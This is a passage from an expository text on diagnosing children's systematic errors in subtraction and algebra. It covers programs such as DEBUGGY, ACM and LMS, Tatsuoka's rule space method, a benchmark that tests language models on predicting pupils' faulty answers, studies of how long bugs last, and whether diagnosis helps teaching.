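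1. Compare the pupil's answers with those that each bug in the library would give.
2. Keep a small set of bugs, perhaps ten, that match some of the answers.
3. Form all the pairs of these bugs. Also pair them with bugs from a stored list of those that are hard to spot because other bugs often cover them up.
4. From these 200 or so pairs, keep the ones that match the pupil's answers best.
5. Add further bugs to these in the same way, and stop when the match no longer improves.

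DEBUGGY did not examine most of the possible combinations of bugs, so it could miss a pair if one of the two bugs matched none of the student's answers by itself. The stored list reduced this risk.

The program could diagnose pupils without their being present, so a teacher could give the test, mail in the answers and receive the diagnoses a few days later.

A search like this always produces a best match, even for a pupil who guessed every answer, so the investigator also has to decide whether the match is good enough. Requiring a perfect match would be too strict, because a single slip would rule out a correct diagnosis.

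### A pupil with two bugs

The pupil who wrote 78 for 306 − 138 and 24 for 34 − 14 is a good test case for the method. The table compares all eight answers VanLehn printed with the answers that five candidate procedures would give.

| Problem | Pupil | Standard method | Borrow-Across-Zero | Always-Borrow-Left | Diff-N-N=N | Borrow-Across-Zero and Diff-N-N=N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 306 − 138 | 78 | 168 | 78 | 78 | 168 | 178 |
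| 80 − 4 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| 183 − 95 | 88 | 88 | 88 | gets stuck | 88 | 88 |
| 702 − 11 | 691 | 691 | 691 | 691 | 691 | 691 |
| 3005 − 28 | 1087 | 2977 | 1087 | 1087 | 2977 | 1087 |
| 7002 − 239 | 4873 | 6763 | 4873 | 4873 | 6763 | 4873 |
| 34 − 14 | 24 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| 251 − 47 | 244 | 204 | 204 | 114 | 244 | 244 |
| **Matches** | | 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Three bugs explain some of the errors and would pass the first round. Always-Borrow-Left is a strong alternative to Borrow-Across-Zero because it gives the same wrong answers to all three problems that require borrowing across a zero, but two other problems count against it. In 251 − 47, the pupil left the 2 in the hundreds column alone, whereas a pupil with this bug would have reduced it to 1. In 183 − 95, a pupil with this bug would reduce the 1 to 0 when borrowing for the ones column and then have nothing to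 borrow for the tens.

Diff-N-N=N explains the two errors that Borrow-Across-Zero leaves unexplained, so together they match seven of the eight answers. Pairing Diff-N-N=N with Always-Borrow-Left matches only five. The first pair fails only on 306 − 138, where it predicts a leading 1. It would match all eight answers if a pupil with Diff-N-N=N left that column blank, so whether a diagnosis fits every answer can depend on exactly how a bug is defined.

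The rival explanation is that the learner believes 4 − 4 = 4. Combined with Borrow-Across-Zero, this false fact also reproduces all eight answers, but a program that classifies every wrong fact as a slip does not test it.

### The likelihood of a set of answers

The likelihood of a procedure is the probability that a pupil using it would give the answers this pupil gave. It is a more exact measure than the number of matches, which doesn't show how much better a procedure with seven matches is than one with six.

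Suppose that the pupil makes a slip on a proportion *s* of problems, and that a slip is equally likely to produce any of *m* wrong answers. If a procedure fails to match *k* of the *n* answers on a test, the likelihood is

*L* = (1 − *s*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × (*s*/*m*)ᵏ.

Each extra mismatch divides the procedure's likelihood by *m*(1 − *s*)/*s*, where *s* is the slip rate and *m* is the number of possible wrong answers. If the slip rate is 5% and there are 20 possible wrong answers, roughly the number that differ from a two-digit answer in one digit, each extra mismatch divides the likelihood by 380.

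The ten-item test below compares Borrow-Across-Zero with Always-Borrow-Left for an invented pupil.

| Problem | Pupil | Borrow-Across-Zero | Always-Borrow-Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 − 32 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 52 − 38 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 93 − 47 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 702 − 11 | 691 | 691 | 691 |
| 306 − 138 | 78 | 78 | 78 |
| 504 − 167 | 247 | 247 | 247 |
| 600 − 245 | 265 | 265 | 265 |
| 365 − 109 | 256 | 256 | 166 |
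| 874 − 236 | 628 | 638 | 548 |
| 681 − 254 | 427 | 427 | 337 |

Borrow-Across-Zero has one mismatch, so its likelihood is 0.95⁹ × 0.0025, or about 0.0016. Always-Borrow-Left has three, and its likelihood is 0.95⁷ × 0.0025³, or about 0.00000001. The ratio is 380², or 144,400 to 1.

All of this evidence comes from two problems, 365 − 109 and 681 − 254. The two bugs give the same answers on the first seven problems, so those problems can't distinguish between them. The pupil's answer to 874 − 236 doesn't help, because it contains a slip and matches neither prediction.

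The investigator should also consider how common each bug is. Langley and colleagues listed 51 occurrences of Borrow-Across-Zero in VanLehn's data, while VanLehn counted six pupils with Always-Borrow-Left. If these counts are comparable, the odds favoured Borrow-Across-Zero by about 8 to 1 before the test, and the test raises them to over a million to one.

These figures are simplified, because slips produce some wrong answers more often than others. A pupil who forgets to reduce a digit gives the same answer that Borrow-No-Decrement predicts, so a single mismatch of that kind should count for much less than 380. The investigator also has to estimate the slip rate from data other than the disputed errors, such as problems on which all the candidate procedures agree. Raising the rate to 50% to accommodate a pupil with many errors cuts the factor from 380 to 20 and makes it easier to call the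 pupil careless.

### Extra bugs and missing bugs

Adding a bug to a diagnosis often improves the match even if the pupil doesn't have that bug. A library of 104 bugs contains 5,356 pairs and 182,104 sets of three, and together these predict many wrong answers to each problem. Brown and colleagues' 26 faults and combinations gave 25 different wrong answers to 15300 − 9522, so a slip on such a problem may well match one of the predicted answers by chance.

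Suppose a test has only one column with two equal digits, and a pupil who usually gets such columns right copies the digit into the answer by mistake. Adding the bug Diff-N-N=N to the diagnosis makes it predict this answer and changes no other prediction. If the test had three such columns in separate problems, and the pupil got two of them right, adding the bug would correct one prediction and spoil two. A test that exercises each bug only once gives little protection against this kind of overfitting.

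One remedy is to add a bug to the diagnosis only if it improves the likelihood by more than its rarity counts against it. Suppose that half of all pupils with Borrow-Across-Zero have a second bug, which is equally likely to be any of the other 103. Then, before anyone sees the answers, a pupil is 103 times as likely to have Borrow-Across-Zero alone as to have it with Diff-N-N=N. For VanLehn's pupil, adding Diff-N-N=N removes one mismatch, which multiplies the likelihood by 380, so the odds favor the two-bug diagnosis by less than 4 to 1. If the definition of Diff-N-N=N allows for the blank in 306 − 138, adding it removes two mismatches, and the odds rise to about 1,400 to 1. Another remedy is to fit the diagnosis to half of the test and check whether it predicts the other half.

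A bug missing from the library causes the opposite problem. If DEBUGGY's library lacked Borrow-Across-Zero, the best remaining candidate for the ten-item test might be Always-Borrow-Left. It has three mismatches and the standard method has four, so a program that only compared candidates would choose it. The teacher would then explain that you borrow from the next column, not the leftmost one. The pupil already knows this, as the correct answer of 256 for 365 − 109 shows.

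The investigator can sometimes catch such a mistake by checking whether the best candidate fits the answers well enough by itself. At a slip rate of 5%, a pupil would make three or more slips in ten problems only about 1% of the time, so this diagnosis should be rejected. But if the test had left out its last three problems, Always-Borrow-Left would match every answer, and this check would not catch the mistake. Some real pupils' answers fitted much better after VanLehn expanded DEBUGGY's library with bugs that his theory predicted.

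### Learning the rules from the answers

Langley and Ohlsson's program ACM (Automated Cognitive Modeler) uses the basic actions of subtraction rather than a list of bugs. The investigator supplies these actions: add ten to a digit, reduce a digit by one, write the difference between two digits, copy down a top digit, and move between columns. The program is built on the assumption that pupils perform these actions correctly but may perform them at the wrong times.

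ACM first searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the pupil's answer. For the correct answer to 93 − 25, Langley and colleagues gave a path of seven steps: move left, reduce the 9, move back, add ten to the 3, subtract 5 from 13, go on to the tens column, and subtract 2 from 8. For the wrong answer 72, the path has three steps: subtract 3 from 5, go on to the tens column, and subtract 2 from 9.

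The number of possible paths grows very fast, so the program limits its search in several ways:

- It abandons a path as soon as one of its digits differs from the pupil's.
- It tries no path more than one step longer than the correct one, because faulty methods usually take fewer steps.
- It excludes implausible actions, such as reducing the same digit twice in a row.

Langley and colleagues roughly estimated that excluding implausible actions cut the search on a four-column problem from over eleven days to about a minute. However, ACM could then no longer represent some real bugs, such as one in which the pupil reduces a digit in the bottom number.

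The program then works out when the pupil uses each action. It treats each action on the path as an example of when the pupil uses it, and each possible action that would have led off the path as an example of when the pupil doesn't. It looks for conditions that separate the two groups, measures how well each condition separates them using the chi-squared statistic, and drops conditions that make no significant difference.

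Langley and colleagues showed how this works for a pupil with Smaller-From-Larger, who answers 647 − 45 with 602, 885 − 297 with 612 and 83 − 44 with 41. The first answer is correct and gives ACM too little evidence to settle on a condition. To get the second answer, the pupil must take 5 from 7, 8 from 9 and 2 from 8. The pupil subtracts from the larger digit each time, but that digit is on top only in the last of these. ACM therefore learns that the pupil subtracts from the larger digit, wherever it is. On the third problem, this rule leads directly to the pupil's answer. ACM has found Smaller-From-Larger without being told that the bug exists.

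When several paths lead to the same answer, ACM builds a set of rules from each path and keeps the set that best accounts for the pupil's work on all the problems so far. If no set can explain the next answer, ACM treats this as a change of method and starts a new set.

Langley and colleagues tested ACM on the eleven most common subtraction bugs, with twenty problems for each, and it produced a plausible set of rules every time. For Borrow-From-Zero, ACM's rules change the zero to ten and then reduce it to nine, while Brown and Burton's version writes the nine directly, but both give the same answers. In another test, ACM received ten correct answers followed by ten produced by the Smaller-From-Larger bug, and it found the point where the method changed.

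But a computer had generated all of these answers without slips, and Langley and colleagues had not yet tried the program on real pupils. VanLehn pointed out that a program of this kind needs much more of a pupil's work than one with a bug library, because it has more possible diagnoses to choose from. Picking one bug from a library of 104 takes about 6.7 bits of information. Picking one of the 10,240 rules that ACM can build from ten conditions and ten actions takes about 13.3 bits, and a full diagnosis needs several rules. Having more possible diagnoses also increases the risk of overfitting.

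Langley and colleagues also questioned whether a teacher needs the pupil's full set of rules. They suggested looking for the path to the pupil's answer that breaks the fewest principles of arithmetic, such as the principle that any amount added to one column must come out of another. Borrow-No-Decrement breaks this principle because the pupil adds ten to one column without taking it from another. A teacher could then explain the principle rather than correct the step. This approach assumes that pupils have bugs because they misunderstand the principles. Langley and colleagues acknowledged that Resnick and Omanson had found experimental evidence against this assumption, but they did not think the evidence was strong enough to justify abandoning the idea.

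### Mal-rules in algebra

In algebra, researchers usually describe errors as *mal-rules*, faulty rules that take the place of correct ones. Derek Sleeman's Leeds Modelling System (LMS) stored both correct rules and mal-rules. It modelled each pupil as a set of these rules and searched for a set that would produce the pupil's answers. It therefore still depended on a list, but one made up of single rules it could combine rather than complete faulty procedures.

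Sleeman (1984), in *Mis-generalization*, proposed generating many of the entries by breaking a correct rule into stages, then omitting one or replacing it with something inappropriate. A pupil who moves a number to the other side of an equation without changing its sign has omitted a stage, as has one who goes from 4*x* = 6 to *x* = 6, forgetting to divide by 4. When simplifying *x* = 6/4, some pupils divide only the top by 2 and write 3/4, while others divide only the bottom and write 6/2.

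This recipe also produces mal-rules that Sleeman had never seen. A pupil who left out other stages of the division would write *x* = 6/ or *x* = /4. To explain their absence, Sleeman suggested that pupils have some idea of what an acceptable answer looks like, much as Brown and VanLehn supposed that pupils reject answers with gaps in them.

LMS could diagnose most of the difficulties that 15-year-olds had. When Sleeman used the same rules with 24 pupils a year younger, LMS failed to diagnose a high percentage of their errors. He went through these pupils' work by hand and then interviewed them.

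The interviews also revealed another kind of error. Two pupils worked on 6*x* = 3*x* + 12, whose solution is *x* = 4. One wrote 9*x* = 12 and got 4/3. He explained that he had moved the 3*x* to the left-hand side, so his only mistake was not changing its sign. The other wrote 2*x* = 9 and got 9/2, and said only that he had done it all in one step.

A program could explain the second pupil's working with two mal-rules. If he read 6*x* as 6 + *x* and 3*x* as 3 + *x*, the equation became 6 + *x* = 3 + *x* + 12. Moving the *x* to the left without changing its sign, and the 6 correctly to the right, gives 2*x* = 9. Sleeman argued that such a pupil has misunderstood the notation, which is more serious than leaving out a step. He thought the interviews were essential for telling these two kinds of error apart, since the written work alone could suggest two ordinary mal-rules.

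He also noticed that pupils who applied a rule correctly in simple equations often got the same rule wrong in harder ones. This is a problem for any program that looks for one fixed set of rules, because it may take different rules to describe the same pupil's work on easy and hard problems.

### Using only right and wrong marks

All these programs need the pupil's actual answers, but many large tests record only whether each answer was right or wrong. Kikumi Tatsuoka, of the University of Illinois, developed a method called rule space for such tests. It builds on item response theory, a family of statistical models that relate a pupil's chance of getting a question right to the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty.

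Tatsuoka (1987), in *Toward an Integration of Item-Response Theory and Cognitive Error Diagnosis*, noted that odd patterns of marks, such as a pupil missing easy questions and getting hard ones right, often match the perfect application of a wrong rule. Testers usually treat these patterns as noise. The rule space method plots each pattern by the pupil's estimated overall level and by how unusual the pattern is for that level. It also plots each wrong rule, using the questions a pupil would get right by following it. Pupils who follow the rule are scattered around that point because they make slips. The method assigns each pupil to the rule that most probably produced their pattern.

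In one of Tatsuoka's examples, on subtracting mixed numbers, about 2.8% of seventh- and eighth-graders who needed a larger numerator took 1 from the whole number and added 10 to the numerator, whatever the denominator was. This works for 4³⁄₁₀ − 1⁷⁄₁₀, because one whole is ten tenths, but for 4²⁄₇ − 1⁵⁄₇ it gives 2⁷⁄₇ instead of 2⁴⁄₇. To reveal the rule, a test needs at least one question with a denominator of 10, which these pupils get right, and one with a different denominator, which they get wrong.

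Writing 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the ten-item test above gives these patterns:

| | Pattern of marks |
|---|---|
| Pupil | 1111000101 |
| Borrow-Across-Zero | 1111000111 |
| Always-Borrow-Left | 1111000000 |
| Borrow-From-Zero | 1111000111 |

The pupil's pattern differs from Borrow-Across-Zero's by one mark and from Always-Borrow-Left's by two, so the marks still point to the right diagnosis, but less clearly than the digits did. Telling Borrow-Across-Zero from Borrow-From-Zero requires the digits.

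Tatsuoka's method also requires the investigator to list the wrong rules beforehand, so, like DEBUGGY, it can give a wrong diagnosis when a rule is missing from the list. Its advantages are that it can use the results of ordinary tests and allows for slips from the start.

### Language models as diagnosticians

A language model has been trained on many descriptions of pupils' errors and might be able to recognise a faulty rule without a purpose-built library. To test this, Chen, Liu and Sonkar (2026), in *MalruleLib*, wrote short programs for 101 mal-rules documented in 67 publications on learning and mathematics education. The mal-rules cover topics from whole-number arithmetic to early algebra. They also wrote 498 problem templates with variable numbers, including some word problems. For each problem, the software produces two step-by-step solutions, a correct one and one that a pupil with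 the mal-rule would give. It can generate over a million problems.

In the main task, a model sees one of a pupil's wrong answers and has to predict the pupil's answer to another problem. For example, a pupil with Borrow-No-Decrement writes 124 for 408 − 384. The model might then have to predict the pupil's answer to a word problem about a shop that had 561 items and sold 526. The correct answer is 35, but this pupil would say 45. The task resembles the check at the end of the BUGGY game.

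Chen and colleagues tested nine models, ranging from 4 billion to 120 billion parameters, on 12,706 pairs of problems. Both problems came from the same template in 5,006 pairs and from different templates in the other 7,700. In a separate task, the models received a description of the mal-rule instead of an example. The table gives the percentage of correct responses for all nine models and for two of them.

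| Task | Average of nine models | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem correctly | 65.7 | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| Predict the pupil's answer from a description | 32.3 | 48.8 | 17.4 |
| Predict from one answer, same template | 56.1 | 77.1 | 61.1 |
| The same, with the pupil's steps shown | 64.6 | 81.5 | 55.7 |
| Predict from one answer, different template | 40.5 | 56.9 | 39.1 |
| The same, with the pupil's steps shown | 46.5 | 60.9 | 34.6 |

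Every model did worse when the template changed, which suggests that some successes came from copying the form of the example without working out the pupil's rule. Eight of the nine models did better when shown the pupil's steps, and Qwen3-4B did worse. Results varied by topic, from 82% for functions to 29% for coordinate geometry, with whole-number operations at 46%.

How well a model solved problems was a poor indication of how well it predicted a pupil's errors. Qwen3-4B solved slightly more problems than gpt-oss-120b but was much worse at predicting answers across templates.

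The models did worse with a description than with an example. Chen and colleagues suggested that this was because a phrase such as "distribute the square root" leaves the model to decide exactly how the pupil would do it, and because developers train models to correct mistakes rather than reproduce them.

The scores probably understate what language models can do. All nine models tested were open-weight models released in 2024 or 2025, and none was among the strongest available when Chen and colleagues published their results. The models also scored only 55% to 70% on simply solving school problems, which is surprisingly low, so unclear wording or strict marking may have lowered their scores on every task.

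One example also isn't always enough to identify the rule. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a pupil who does addition before subtraction answers 29 − 28 + 12 with −11. A pupil who works from right to left would write −11 too. The two would differ on 20 − 4 − 3, where the right-to-left pupil writes 19 and the other gets the correct answer, 13. A model shown only the first problem could infer the wrong rule and still have made a reasonable diagnosis.

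In other respects the test was easier than diagnosing a real child. Each simulated pupil had a single mal-rule and never made a slip, so the models never had to separate two mal-rules or decide which errors were slips.

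## How much of children's work the method explains, and how long a bug lasts

Unlike the simulated pupils in MalruleLib, real pupils make slips, combine bugs and sometimes change their method partway through a test, so a diagnostic program finds no bug in much of their work. In the Southbay study, VanLehn analysed 1,147 tests with DEBUGGY, which found bugs in 375 pupils, or 33%. Many of the other pupils knew how to subtract and made at most a few slips, so not all of the remaining two-thirds are failures of the method.

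### How many pupils get a diagnosis

VanLehn also gave figures by school grade for one study. The first two rows below are his, and the other two follow from them.

| | Third grade | Fourth grade | Fifth grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils with a stable bug | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Pupils with no bug | 19% | 39% | 60% |
| Neither | 32% | 34% | 27% |
| Stable bugs as a share of pupils who were not bug-free | 60% | 44% | 33% |

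VanLehn attributed the fall in the first row to older pupils having learned the correct method. The last row is less encouraging for the diagnostic method, which found a stable bug in three out of five third-graders who were still making errors, but in only one out of three such fifth-graders. Perhaps the older pupils' remaining faults were rarer or less regular, or affected too few problems to identify.

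Orey and Burton (1992) gave a harsher estimate in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, writing that programs of this kind fail to diagnose about half of the children they analyse. (This is John Burton, not the Richard Burton who wrote DEBUGGY.) If the three grades in the table were equally large, 182 of every 300 pupils would not be bug-free, and 93 of those 182, or 51%, would have no stable bug. The same tests can therefore show that a third of pupils have bugs and that half go undiagnosed, if the second figure leaves out the pupils who had nothing to diagnose.

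Brown and Burton's first large collection was slightly bigger than the Southbay one. According to *Error Patterns* (Orey, 1987), it covered 1,325 pupils who each took a 15-item subtraction test, giving nearly 20,000 answers. Their program classed each pupil as consistent, fairly consistent or inconsistent, depending on how many of the pupil's answers matched a bug. Counting the "fairly consistent" pupils as explained gives a higher coverage figure from the same program output.

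The threshold also affects comparisons between studies. In the mid-1970s, the educational researcher Cox examined 564 pupils in grades 1 to 6 and called an error systematic if the pupil followed the same wrong procedure on three problems out of five. About 56% of the pupils made systematic errors, 10% made errors that seemed random, and the rest made no errors or only slips. VanLehn's figure for systematic errors was 33%, but VanLehn used a stricter standard, normally requiring at least three-quarters of a diagnosis's predictions to be right. Cox also tested several operations, which gave each pupil more chances to show a systematic error.

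### Counting pupils and counting errors

Young and O'Shea (1981) reported a seemingly much better result. Their production rules accounted for about two-thirds of the errors, excluding fact errors, that ten-year-olds made on more than 1,500 subtraction problems.

This percentage is a share of errors, whereas VanLehn's is a share of pupils. For example, five pupils might make 20 errors between them. One has Smaller-From-Larger, which explains all 12 of that pupil's errors. The other four make two errors each, and these fit no bug. The method then explains 60% of the errors, but the errors of only one pupil in five. Counting errors favours the method because a pupil with a common bug goes wrong on nearly every problem that requires borrowing. Young and O'Shea also removed the fact errors before calculating the percentage, which raises it further.

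They had also adjusted their rules to fit these same children's answers. Their eight final versions of the procedure reproduced 160 errors but also predicted 32 that the children did not make, about one in six of all the errors predicted. These false predictions arose because a child with a faulty rule doesn't always follow it. A count of the errors explained leaves them out, and an investigator could raise that count simply by adding rules that predict more errors.

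The share of answers a program explains can depend heavily on which answers are counted. In a more recent study, using data from about 300 pupils, the program that Feldman and colleagues wrote to infer pupils' faulty combinations of skills reproduced 86% of the answers that contained clear systematic mistakes. Those answers made up only 13% of the total, so the program explained about 11% of all answers. Most of the remaining answers may have been correct or contained slips, in which case there was no faulty procedure to find.

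In subtraction, the method seems to diagnose about half of the pupils whose errors are not just slips. It probably explains a larger share of these pupils' errors, since the pupils it can diagnose tend to make many.

### The size of the catalogues

By the early 1980s, researchers had compiled lists of bugs for several skills. VanLehn reported 76 observed bugs in subtraction, 68 in adding fractions, 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers, and several dozen in solving simple linear equations.

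A catalogue of bugs grows as researchers examine more tests, and the subtraction list came from thousands of pupils, so these totals don't show that subtraction offers more ways to go wrong than signed numbers. The count also depends on how finely the analysts divide the errors, which is partly why VanLehn's total is below the 89 of three years earlier. DEBUGGY's library, which Orey put at 110 single bugs and 20 compound ones, was larger than either because it included procedures that nobody had seen a pupil use.

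Most bugs in the library are rare. In the Southbay tests, VanLehn counted 64 occurrences of Stops-Borrow-At-Zero, in which the pupil doesn't take one from a zero but still adds ten to the column that needed it. He found only one occurrence of a bug in which the pupil takes one from the bottom digit when the top digit is zero. Adding more rare bugs to a library therefore increases its coverage only slightly and raises the risk of overfitting.

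Sorting errors into a catalogue also takes judgement. A pupil who writes 6 for 6 × 0 in the middle of a long multiplication may believe that any number times zero is that number, or may have copied the top digit or added 6 and 0.

### A bug that changes during a test

Brown and VanLehn expected some pupils to have no fixed bug. In repair theory, the pupil's incomplete procedure stays the same, but the pupil can improvise a different way past the difficulty each time it comes up. In the pupil's written work, this looks like one bug replacing another without any teaching in between, and they called it *bug migration*. They predicted it in 1980, before anyone had found evidence of it, and VanLehn later found it in pupils' tests. He considered this strong support for the theory.

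VanLehn printed the test of the pupil who was unsure which column to borrow from, and it shows migration. On three early problems, the pupil skipped the step of taking one from another column, then borrowed correctly on two. On seven later problems, the pupil's work fitted Always-Borrow-Left. The pupil also made slips on four problems.

Always-Borrow-Left fits the pupil's answers to only seven of these twelve problems, so a program looking for one lasting bug could easily class the pupil as inconsistent. A teacher who looked only at the two correct answers might think the pupil had just learned the method. VanLehn's account is simpler, since one gap in the pupil's knowledge explains all twelve answers. Their order also shows that the pupil kept to one solution for several problems before trying another, rather than making a fresh choice on each problem.

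An investigator who allows pupils to switch between bugs can explain almost any set of answers. In VanLehn's Sierra program, one incomplete procedure, which lacked a way to borrow from zero, led to 20 possible sets of answers to a test when the simulated pupil had to repair each kind of impasse the same way throughout. The test had seven columns that required borrowing from a zero, and VanLehn estimated that if the pupil could choose a new repair at each one, there would be about 20⁷ sets of answers, or 1.28 billion, though many would be identical. He therefore turned off migration and scored Sierra only on fixed bugs.

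Migration can explain why a pupil's errors change only if it rules out some changes. Repair theory does this by allowing a pupil to switch only between bugs that repair the same impasse. A pupil who moved from Always-Borrow-Left to copying a digit whenever the top and bottom digits are equal would not fit the theory, because these bugs do not repair the same impasse. One test of the theory would be to compare how often pupils switch between bugs that share an impasse with how often they would do so by chance.

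### Testing the same pupils again

Retests gave mixed results on how long bugs last. VanLehn wrote that pupils who had the same bug throughout a test often still had it two days later, and that some had it six months later. But in a group of 32 pupils whom he tested twice, two days apart, only three (9%) made the same errors both times, while 12 (38%) switched from one bug to another.

Cox tested 64 pupils a year after the original study. Sixteen of them (25%) still made the same systematic error and 11 (17%) made a different one, so more than half of those who still made a systematic error made the same one as before. The other 37 presumably included many who had learned the correct method.

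Cox and VanLehn must have been measuring different things, because it makes no sense that an error would be more likely to last a year than two days, as their results suggest when taken at face value. VanLehn's diagnoses were much more specific. If a pupil handled a difficulty with zeros in two different ways, VanLehn would have recorded a change of bug, whereas Cox might have recorded the same error twice. The two groups of pupils also differed in age, and both were small.

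Changes within a single test seem to be less common, at least in one set of data. Orey noted that Young and O'Shea had found a change of procedure in only two of 51 test papers. In both cases the child made an error consistently for part of the test and then began to get that step right, so neither was a migration to another bug.

### Do bugs change, or only the diagnoses?

In 1990, Hennessy thought that children's performance was much less stable than earlier researchers had suggested, and that those researchers' ways of diagnosing bugs were too subjective to reveal this. She counted any faulty procedure as a bug, however rarely the child used it, and excluded only slips. This removes the category of undiagnosed pupils, because every error that isn't a slip is explained by a bug. But it also makes pupils look less stable, since many of these bugs appear only once.

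The same test paper can count as evidence of a stable bug, no bug or an unstable bug, depending on the definition used. Suppose a pupil answers five problems that require borrowing across a zero, and the answers fit Borrow-Across-Zero on three of them and Borrow-From-Zero on the other two. Under Cox's rule, the pupil has a systematic error. If the investigator requires three-quarters of the predictions to be right, the pupil has no diagnosis. Under Hennessy's definition, the pupil has two bugs and has switched between them.

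Mistakes in diagnosis also make bugs look unstable. If a pupil's bug never changes and a program identifies it correctly on 80% of tests, the program will be right on both of two tests only 64% of the time. In most other cases, the pupil will appear to have changed, lost or acquired a bug. None of the retest figures above allows for this.

Some of the instability is probably real rather than a product of the analysis. The pupil whose test VanLehn printed changed method in three long runs, which a few misdiagnosed slips would not produce. But the proportion of pupils who migrate, 12 out of 32 in VanLehn's group, could be much too high. A longer test with several problems for each suspected difficulty would give a better estimate, as would the pupils' written working. Young and O'Shea found the children's worksheets crucial because the crossings-out show whether a pupil borrowed and from where.

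Another option is to allow for several possible causes of the same wrong answer. Savi, Deonovic and colleagues built a statistical model of skills that does this, and applied it to more than 25,000 errors in single-digit multiplication.

### Why some bugs last

Repair theory readily explains migration, in which a pupil switches between bugs, but not why many pupils keep the same bug. If a repair leaves the underlying procedure unchanged, the pupil should be free to choose a different repair next time. A pupil who met the same impasse seven times, with four equally attractive repairs each time, would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of choosing the same one throughout.

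VanLehn rejected the simplest explanation, that these pupils know only one repair, because some stable bugs involve two impasses with a different repair for each. A pupil with such a bug must know at least two repairs, but always uses each one at the same impasse.

Brown and VanLehn had suggested in 1980 that pupils remember which repair worked for a kind of impasse, and they called this memory a *patch*. A pupil who soon forgets the patch will migrate, and one who remembers it for months will have a stable bug. Patches would also account for the runs of similar answers in the migrating pupil's test.

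By 1987 VanLehn had abandoned the idea of patches. A patch is a rule for what to do in a certain situation, much like the other rules in the procedure, so he saw no reason to suppose that pupils store it separately. He also couldn't find a satisfactory way to write a patch for Always-Borrow-Left, in which the repair consists of ignoring part of a description. He proposed instead that pupils learn from their own improvised answers the same way they learn from a teacher's examples. A pupil who gets stuck and takes one from the leftmost column may form a new, faulty rule if they pay attention to the result. Otherwise they will get stuck again at the next such problem.

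VanLehn called the proposal largely speculative and had not yet written a program to test it. If it is right, a test can do some harm by giving three-column problems to pupils who have had only the two-column lesson, because they would improvise and some would learn what they improvised. They could learn the correct step instead if they had a teacher or textbook to consult when they got stuck.

In VanLehn's figures, 13% of the fifth-graders still had a stable bug, which suggests that some bugs outlast most or all of the subtraction lessons. The fifth-graders and third-graders were different children, so the figures can't show how long any one child had kept a bug. VanLehn thought that bugs in the middle of the lessons might be a sign of healthy learning, but that the traditional view of bugs as bad habits might be correct for older pupils.

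### Does the diagnosis help a teacher?

In planning computer tutors, Brown and Burton assumed that a teacher who knows a pupil's bug can correct it more effectively. Orey and Burton doubted that error patterns were the right thing to look for. They compared the pattern in a child's answers with a clinical diagnosis, in which an interviewer sets tasks and asks questions to find out what the child understands. They found the two unrelated and preferred the interview.

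Orey's earlier thesis compared the two measures in only five eight-year-olds, whom he had chosen for their error patterns. Five children are too few to show that two measures are unrelated, and he concluded at the time that a good diagnostic system should use both. The measures may differ because they assess different abilities. Orey cited a pupil who earned money keeping score in a bowling alley, which takes fairly complicated mental arithmetic, but couldn't do bowling problems when his teacher set them in class.

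A more direct test is to teach some pupils with the diagnosis and others without it. Sleeman and his colleagues did this in a series of studies of high-school algebra, published in 1989. For some pupils, human tutors identified the error and explained why it was wrong. For others, they retaught the correct procedure whatever the type of error. Both groups did better than pupils who received no help, but neither did better than the other. Sleeman and his colleagues concluded that for skills taught mainly as rules, a conventional teaching program would work as well as one that diagnosed errors.

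Nicolson (1992), in *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*, reached a different conclusion with SUMIT, a program for practising written arithmetic. The child enters each step on the screen, and the program can recognise up to 20 bugs in each of the four operations. When a child adding 37 and 58 enters 8 in the tens column instead of 9, SUMIT displays a reminder to add the carried 1. Nicolson also made a version without these diagnoses. It prompted the child to try again after a mistake, and displayed an explanation of the correct method after three mistakes on a problem.

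He gave a class of nine-year-olds a written subtraction test with 30 problems and split them into two groups with similar scores. Each child used one version of SUMIT for two half-hour sessions and then took an equivalent test. Scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations in the group with diagnosis and by 0.30 in the other, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group with diagnosis did reduce its number of bugs significantly more (*p* < 0.05), in an analysis that left out the children who had scored 29 or 30 on the first test.

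Nicolson pointed out that a few weak pupils in one school accounted for most of the effect. One of them went from 5 correct answers to 30. He also thought pupils benefited less from the diagnosis than from simply practising with the program. His "bugs" were individual errors he had sorted into types. He didn't require a child to repeat an error before counting it, so some may have been slips.

The versions also differed in how soon they gave useful advice, although he regarded diagnosis as the only difference. Children with the diagnostic version got useful advice after their first mistake, while the others usually had to make three before the program explained anything. A reminder to add the carried 1 also tells the child the correct step, whatever the reason for the error. The advantage may therefore have come from earlier advice about the correct step rather than from diagnosing the child's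 bug.

Nicolson suggested several reasons why his result differed from Sleeman's. His messages were short, whereas explaining an algebra error took time that the tutors could have used to teach the correct method. He had also based his list of bugs on errors children had made with an earlier version of the program. If weaker pupils are told only that they are wrong, they may invent a patch that is hard to remove later.

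Bug migration is another reason why reteaching may work as well as explaining the pupil's mistake. If a pupil improvises a different answer each time the top digit is zero, explaining what was wrong with the last answer addresses only that one. Teaching the pupil how to borrow from a zero removes the need to improvise. The teacher then needs to know which step is missing, but not which bug the pupil showed that day. An experiment to separate these possibilities would help both groups after the first mistake, telling one group what they did wrong and the other only what to do next.

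## What a matching error pattern proves about the underlying procedure

When a program diagnoses Borrow-From-Zero, it is natural to picture a pupil changing a zero to a 9 and forgetting about the hundreds. But the program has only the pupil's answers to go on. The inference from the answers to the procedure has three steps:

1. A particular faulty procedure predicts the pupil's answers, digit for digit.
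2. Chance, slips and the other known procedures would probably have given different answers.
3. The pupil therefore probably uses that procedure.

Brown and VanLehn required a bug to match a whole test, so they thought there was very little chance that bugs were just random errors. They also wrote that bugs seem to be intentional actions reflecting mistaken beliefs about the skill. A match across a whole test is not enough to establish this claim about beliefs. It makes chance a very unlikely explanation, but it counts against another procedure only if that procedure would produce different answers.

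### Why wrong answers reveal more than right ones

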